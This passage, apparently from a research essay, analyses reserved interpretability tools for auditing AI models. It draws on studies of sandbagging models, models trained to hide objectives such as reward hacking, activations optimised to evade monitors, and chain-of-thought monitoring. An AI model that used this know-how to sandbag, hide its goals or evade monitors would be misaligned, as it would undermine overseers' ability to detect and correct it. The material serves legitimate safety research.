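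The guarantee doesn't carry over to interpretability tools. It protects against chance patterns in samples drawn independently from one fixed population. A reserved probe can be wrong for a different reason: the model may represent dishonesty in a way the probe cannot detect, and more data would not correct this. Each round of retraining also changes the activations, so the auditor faces a new population. An analyst who exhausts a held-out set can often collect fresh cases from the same source, but an auditor would need a new tool that fails in different ways from the old one. Auditors can still set a budget and answer sparingly, but they would have to choose the budget by judgement.

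### Tools that miss the same cases

Adding a second reserved tool helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. If two tools each miss a share p of flawed models, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the tool used in training and the reserved audit tool each have a 10 percent chance of missing a problem, the chance that both miss it is 1 percent if their misses are independent and 5.5 percent if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. The difference grows when developers keep retrying.

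| Audit | A flawed model passes | At least one of 20 flawed models passes |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 10% | 88% |
| Two tools, misses correlated at 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| Two tools, independent misses | 1% | 18% |

At a correlation of 1, the second tool adds nothing, as with LRP and gradient times input in some ReLU networks.

The same arithmetic applies when one of the tools was used in training. If training produces a flawed model that evades the first tool, the auditor needs to know how often the second tool fails on models the first one missed. At a correlation of 0.5, the second tool misses 55 percent of those models, compared with 10 percent of flawed models in general. Even the 55 percent figure may be wrong, because training against the first tool can produce kinds of evasion absent from the models used to estimate the correlation.

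Estimating the correlation between two tools' misses takes many models with known flaws. If each tool misses the flaws in 10 of 100 such models, the expected number of shared misses is one when the misses are independent and five or six when their correlation is 0.5. With only ten models and the same miss rate, the expected numbers are 0.1 and 0.55, so an auditor would usually see no shared misses in either case.

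### Deliberate search and ordinary training

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024), in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, found that inputs optimised to evade one monitor of a model's activations sometimes also evaded other monitors, though unevenly. They also found that this evasion reduced the model's performance on a harder task.

A deliberate search of this kind rewards evasion directly and can continue until it succeeds. Ordinary training has no term for the reserved tool in its objective, so it produces evasion of that tool only as a side effect of other changes. Rewarding good task performance discourages evasion that makes the model worse at its task. A successful deliberate search therefore proves that evasion is possible but gives little idea of how often training produces it by accident.

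Which case applies depends on who is doing the audit. An outside auditor who doesn't trust the developer has to plan for the worst case, because a developer who knows the auditor's tool can search for a model that evades it before the audit. Keeping the choice of tool secret therefore helps somewhat. A developer checking its own model for accidental faults is in a better position, at least at first. But if it keeps adjusting the model until the reserved tool detects no faults, it is running a slower version of the same search, even if it doesn't intend to.

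### Auditing games

Another way to judge reserved tools is to give auditors a model with a hidden flaw and see whether they find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test, published by Marks and colleagues in 2025. The model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded, and Marks and colleagues had trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams of human auditors detected the objective without being told what it was.

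That game had no harmless decoys, so it could not show how often the teams would accuse a harmless model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) added decoys. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging (concealing their abilities in tests). The two sandbagging models performed badly unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they had the ability. The other three were decoys that performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, meant to confuse the blue team.

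The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and applying linear probes for deception. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and flagged all three harmless models. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks where reading transcripts was much less effective. But they also reacted to the double negatives, and the blue team struggled to decide which of its contradictory readings to trust. It was then allowed to train the models for another 80 person-hours. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one the team had missed. Because the same training sometimes improved harmless models too, the blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, no better than if it had flagged every model.

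False alarms weaken the protection a reserved tool gives. The earlier calculation assumed that 90 percent of models without the flaw pass. If only 40 percent of them pass, and a tenth of retrained models are free of the flaw, the chance that the first model to pass is flawed rises from 33 to 53 percent. The developers also have to reject more good models before one passes, which makes it tempting to explain away the tool's warnings.

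Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools on a larger scale. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or criticising proposed AI regulation. They instilled each behaviour with either documents that describe it or conversations that demonstrate it, then used two methods to stop the copies from confessing when questioned, which gave 56 models. The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with a model and use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

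With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tools used only prompts. One of them, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent, had a second AI model write many opening passages of plain text for the target model to continue, and the agent looked for clues in the continuations. Tools that read or altered activations did less well. One that pushed activations in a supposedly honest direction lowered the rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the altered models admitted to faults they didn't have.

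The results are more favourable for some individual behaviours. For one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, and in 14 with a model trained to describe activations in words. But it succeeded in 15 with a prompt-based tool. In another case, the sparse autoencoder displayed features about programming tests for a model that cheated on such tests, but the agent failed to draw the right conclusion. A reserved tool may thus show the evidence and still give no protection if the auditor can't use it. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when the benchmark appeared, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may narrow this gap.

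Nobody trained the AuditBench models against a probe or an attribution method, so the benchmark gives only indirect evidence about transfer of evasion. The closest evidence comes from models that had learned their behaviour from documents. When the training against confession used only examples of good answers, activation-based tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. When the training also penalised confessions explicitly, the same tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 points compared with chat alone. The penalty may have made the models' activations harder to read. It could equally have left them as readable as before but removed the slips in conversation that the agent needed to confirm a suspicion. Testing the tools without an agent to interpret their output would distinguish between these explanations.

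The red team in Taylor and colleagues' game chose its decoys' odd habits to mislead the blue team, and the double negatives did mislead the probes. But it trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's outputs, not to lower a probe's score. In both experiments, researchers also added the flaws deliberately through brief additional training, which may leave clearer traces in the activations than a flaw that develops gradually.

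### What laboratories say they keep out of training

The reserved audit tool that OpenAI describes is the chain of thought. In its work on evaluating how well monitors can read this text, OpenAI explains that earlier chat models, when asked to think step by step, had to make their reasoning as helpful and harmless as any other output. Its reasoning models, by contrast, learn through reinforcement learning that the chain of thought is a private space where they can think what they like without punishment. The paper that Mowshowitz discusses recommends leaving chains of thought unrestricted for monitoring and not putting strong optimisation pressure on them. Jeffrey Ladish, whom he quotes, said at the time that Anthropic had stated the same policy.

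These statements concern text that a model writes, not probes or attribution methods, and we can't infer a policy for one from a policy for the other. Text is also a weaker reserved audit tool in one respect. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, also quoted by Mowshowitz, warned that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the chain of thought, even if nobody had ever trained on that text.

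Commercial pressure makes the policy hard to keep. Users like to see a model's reasoning, but a company that displays it will want to train it to be presentable. Long chains of thought also cost money, so developers have a reason to shorten them. Mowshowitz suggests showing users a summary, or showing the full text only when it passes a separate safety check, so that the company doesn't have to train the original reasoning.

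A laboratory can also expose a reserved audit tool to training by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case in which some of OpenAI's graders had seen the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI argued that this did little harm, because it had no easily measured effect on the graders' rewards and a score for how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research regards this as moderately strong evidence against serious damage, because it rules out a very large effect. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so there is no direct comparison for that model.
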